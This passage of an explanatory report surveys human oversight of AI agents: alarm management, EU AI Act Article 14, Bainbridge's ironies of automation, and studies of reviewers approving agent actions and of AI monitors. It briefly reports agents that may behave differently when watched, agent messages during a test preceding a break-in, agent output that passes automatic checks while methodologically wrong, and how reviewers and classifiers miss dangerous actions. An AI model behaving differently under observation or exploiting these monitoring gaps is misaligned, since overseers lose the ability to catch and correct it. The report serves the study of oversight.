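- **Backlog.** Record how many alerts are waiting and how old the oldest is at the worst point of the day, not just on average.
- **Alerts closed without inspection.** Count the alerts that supervisors close without opening the evidence. Software can't tell whether someone read what they opened, but two seconds is too short for a long session.

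If supervisors leave many alerts uninspected, they may not have enough time to inspect them all, and retraining would not give them more. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

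### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output too much, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to bring the system to a stop in a safe state. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

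These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. AI in machinery will get its own version of the requirements under a separate law.

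Many coding agents will fall outside Article 14, because whether an agent is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on whether it can delete a database.

Seeded tests and drills alone would not show compliance. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't mention either kind of test. Experienced staff could get excellent scores despite a poor design, even if the company hasn't given them the information or the means to intervene that the law requires.

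The tests would still be useful evidence for several of its requirements. A timed drill can show whether the stop button works and leaves the system in a safe state. Mixing wrong recommendations in with correct ones can show whether supervisors trust the system too much, which a training certificate can't. Without such tests, a provider could supply a clear display, a manual and a stop button without anyone knowing whether supervisors would notice a failure.

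A draft European standard on human oversight may settle how much testing regulators expect. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until October 7, 2026.

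## Choosing which practices to carry over to AI systems

Most of the evidence on alarm limits, checklists and seeded tests comes from people monitoring refineries, aircraft and X-ray screens. A company that wants to use these practices with AI agents has to judge how much of that evidence still applies.

The simplest argument for carrying practices over to AI systems is that the supervisor is still a person. People overlook rare targets whether they are looking for tumors or dangerous commands. And when few of an agent's actions are dangerous, most of an accurate AI monitor's flags can still be false, as with the pump alert.

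*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research in which people supervised less well when they had to watch several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure, and notes that people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, and names alarm management as a field that already works on this problem.

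### Monitoring and taking over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how engineers who automate a plant because they think people are unreliable still leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. These tasks are usually checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought people were poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do the watching. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

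The computer also decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge called checking its decisions "an impossible task".

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use and because it takes time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift for this reason. Someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time, and usually something is already wrong with the plant. A developer who has to take over an agent's half-finished work after not following it for two hours is in much the same position.

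She advises making a shutdown automatic when it is simple and cheap. If the process can safely run for several minutes while people work out what is happening, they can decide whether to stop it. If it fails within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found the same problems in newer technology and some new ones in cloud computing. It relied on published or reported cases, so it can't show how common these problems are.

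### What a supervisor needs in order to act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes if necessary. It treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening.

Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention also requires that the person has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that there is an action that would work in the time available.

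The list helps locate a failure. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked information because no gauge showed whether water covered the core. In June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' messages during a test but misjudged what they meant and let the test continue. A better display might have helped in the first case, but probably not in the second.

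Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from slower work, such as noticing over several weeks that a model is getting worse and retraining it. They warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before deployment. They tried out their framework by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, this exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the checking to the other. They haven't measured whether organizations that use the template prevent more harm.

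### Failures that nobody has listed

Aircraft makers and plant designers list the faults they expect and write alarms and checklists for them. But nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance for a general-purpose agent, because developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*).

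This weakens any practice that starts from a known fault, such as a checklist for a particular failure, suppression by plant state, or a drill based on past incidents. But older systems differ only in degree. The Lion Air crew had no checklist that mentioned MCAS, and no single checklist covered everything that broke on the Qantas A380.

Symptom-based procedures carry over to AI systems best, because they start from what has to stay safe. For an agent, that might mean keeping private data inside the company, keeping the backups intact, and being able to stop the run. The evidence for such procedures still comes from nuclear plants. Bainbridge gave similar advice on training, arguing that instructors should teach general strategies because a simulator can't reproduce an unknown fault. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide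 intelligence.

### Hidden errors in a biology laboratory

Oversight based on a list of things to keep safe can still miss an agent that does harmless work badly. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a fieldwork study by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, shows how hard such errors are to see. Passi and Singh followed a computational biology team that tests agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team sets a task, runs the agents under fixed conditions, and examines the results and logs afterwards.

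One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that turned on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its answers fell within the allowed margin, so it would have passed an automatic check. The lead researcher still called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team had read through the agent's steps and found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, to represent the whole group.

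In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier, whatever method the agent used. This check resembles a symptom-based procedure and has a similar weakness, because the plot can look plausible even when the labels are wrong. For example, two programming languages used in the laboratory start counting from different numbers, and an agent that overlooks this shifts every label by one video frame.

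The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the instructions. When the instructions were sparse, the agent had to work out more of the method itself, and in one small trial it did slightly worse. Fuller instructions made the run cost more and meant that the researchers had already done much of the agent's thinking. Any supervisor who tries to prevent errors by writing longer instructions faces the same choice.

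From these cases, Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only with enough knowledge of the agent, a clear enough view of its work, and enough control over it. They think developers neglect the first two because a pause button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. They recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They want companies that deploy agents to secure access to logs before an incident, decide who can halt an agent, and give that person time for the job.

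The episodes are detailed, but they don't show how often such errors occur, and nobody has tested whether the recommendations would reduce them. The staff were also unusually well placed to find mistakes, because testing agents was their job, they knew the right method, and they could study a finished run for as long as they liked.

### Agents that outpace their reviewers

Most users can't read everything an agent does. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that most agent systems let the agent finish and leave the user to inspect only the result.

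Any practice that puts a person between each action and its effect, including approval prompts, works less well when the system acts quickly. The main substitutes are limits set in advance, automatic stops like those Bainbridge recommended for fast failures, and ways to undo an action. Wu and colleagues suggest checkpoints that let developers reverse an agent's changes to code and, where possible, its other actions, so they don't have to catch every problem beforehand.

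Being able to undo actions also changes the stopping threshold. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm, and letting a real fault run does 99 units more harm than stopping it. The threshold is then a 1% probability of a fault. If a checkpoint cuts the 99 to 9, the threshold rises to 10%, and the supervisor can reasonably let more doubtful actions through. This works for deleted files that have a backup, but not for an email that has already been sent. Wu and colleagues suggest checkpoints as an idea for future studies and don't report testing them.

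They also found that developers who watch an agent's output, and interrupt when they need to, look less closely at its approval requests. Adding one form of supervision can therefore weaken another, so a company can't assume that their benefits add up.

### When a second opinion isn't independent

An AI agent, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is watched, so a clean trial run is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily works. This is less of a problem for seeded tests of supervisors, which measure the person rather than the agent. To check the agents, Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing each agent's summary of its work with the raw log, and planting tasks it can't complete to see whether it admits this. They report no trial of either method as a safeguard.

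An AI monitor may also make the same errors as the agent, which weakens its confirmation. Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check either, since the people in Anthropic's comparison caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can still correct one another. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. The lead agent introduced 45–61% of the errors and caught 41–48% of them, including many of its own. The table shows who caught the errors that someone else had introduced, as a share of all corrections:

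| Experiment | Caught by the person | Caught by the lead agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 8% | 25% |
| 3 | 18% | 22% |

These figures include only errors that somebody noticed, so they omit errors that every agent shared and the person missed, which are the kind that matters most here.

A supervisor can check an agent's claims more independently by looking at the files on disk. The lead agent did this when it corrected the person's statement that the team hadn't collected any data yet. Ordinary software can do some of these checks without an AI model, for example by confirming that a backup exists.

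### Explanations that persuade

Unlike a pump, an AI agent can usually explain what it did. But the explanation comes from the system the supervisor is trying to check, so it may be wrong even if it is fluent.

Clearer explanations don't always make people more accurate. In one of three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

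The alternative is to show reviewers a record that the agent doesn't write. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled that file with individual invoice rows. The reviewer can't see the problem without connecting the request to that earlier step.

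Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

| Prompt | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
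|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, linked | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last step, linking the facts, is the closest anyone has come to testing alarm grouping on people who supervise AI agents. The result looks promising but is inconclusive. After adjustment, linking the facts lowered dangerous approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 dangerous requests whether or not the facts were linked. Most of the overall improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the two simplest prompts left out the instruction reviewers needed.

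The fuller, linked prompt also takes longer. A hundred of them would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the short version. Half of the requests in the experiment were dangerous, which is far more than normal. If the real figure is one in 1,000 and people respond at the same rates, the linked prompt would stop about three more dangerous actions than the short one over 10,000 requests, but people would also refuse about 580 more harmless ones. The linked prompt may be worth using for payments or deletions, but hardly for every file edit.

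On its own, the software behind the prompt detected 89% of 120 violations, and when it blocked actions automatically, one agent's harmful effects fell from 43% to 5%. The people and the software were given different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, if software can establish that an action breaks the user's instruction, there is little reason to ask a tired person to approve it.

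### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly to relying on people, arguing that supervising agents gradually erodes the skills that supervision needs, such as critical judgement and knowledge of the work. Their paper reviews existing work and argues for a position, but reports no experiment of its own.

They also describe how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training may produce more plans like that, and reviewers may then look even less closely.

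Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or assess a finished batch of work instead of single steps. Employers could schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving it. They could also plant errors to detect when a reviewer's attention is failing, and respond to a miss with a break or retraining.

Some of these practices conflict with older advice. Extra questions on every prompt would add to the load that alarm managers try to cut, so they make sense only for a few serious actions. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators attentive, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Airports reduce that problem by telling screeners immediately which threats were tests.

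The paper answers three objections. People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but agents take actions rather than just returning results. Better tools may help, but not if the reviewer is exhausted or lacks expertise. Better-aligned models may need less supervision, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that training on the approvals of tired reviewers will produce such models.

The skill-loss argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. This evidence doesn't establish how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose their skills, or whether breaks and rotation would prevent the loss. Passi and co-authors acknowledge that users may dislike the added friction and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two publications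 aren't fully independent evidence for their shared conclusions.

### Tests of other practices

No published experiment appears to have studied how alert-rate limits, emergency checklists or regular seeded tests affect people who supervise AI agents. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure its testers' performance, not to find out whether planting them regularly would keep people alert.

The nearest test of a lighter load comes from Yan. When an AI model had screened the actions first, people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of eight, but they didn't block more of the unwanted actions. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but didn't reliably save time, because people had to set the rules first. Even 18 prompts is a light load, so the study is weak evidence of how someone would handle hundreds.

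Making failures visible has better support. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily identified faults that made an automatic check fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained confident. This fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. But a check can reveal a failure only if somebody thought to write that check, so the problem of unlisted failures remains.

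*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate their users, offers some support for stopping by default. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, largely because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But watching the agent also divided their attention, and they could overlook manipulation outside the agent's immediate path.

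Alerts that adapt to the supervisor are at an earlier stage of development. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) describes early work on software that learns when to alert a person watching several drones, but it relies on simulated users. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. If that holds more widely, preventing problematic actions will help more than improving how people review them.

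Nearly all of these experiments used short, artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds in much of the research on AI oversight. A company could run a more realistic test on its own staff by giving half of them grouped alerts and half single ones, and planting the same problems for both. It would need about 460 planted problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Hossain's last two prompts. With 40 supervisors each getting one planted problem per week, the test would take about 23 weeks.
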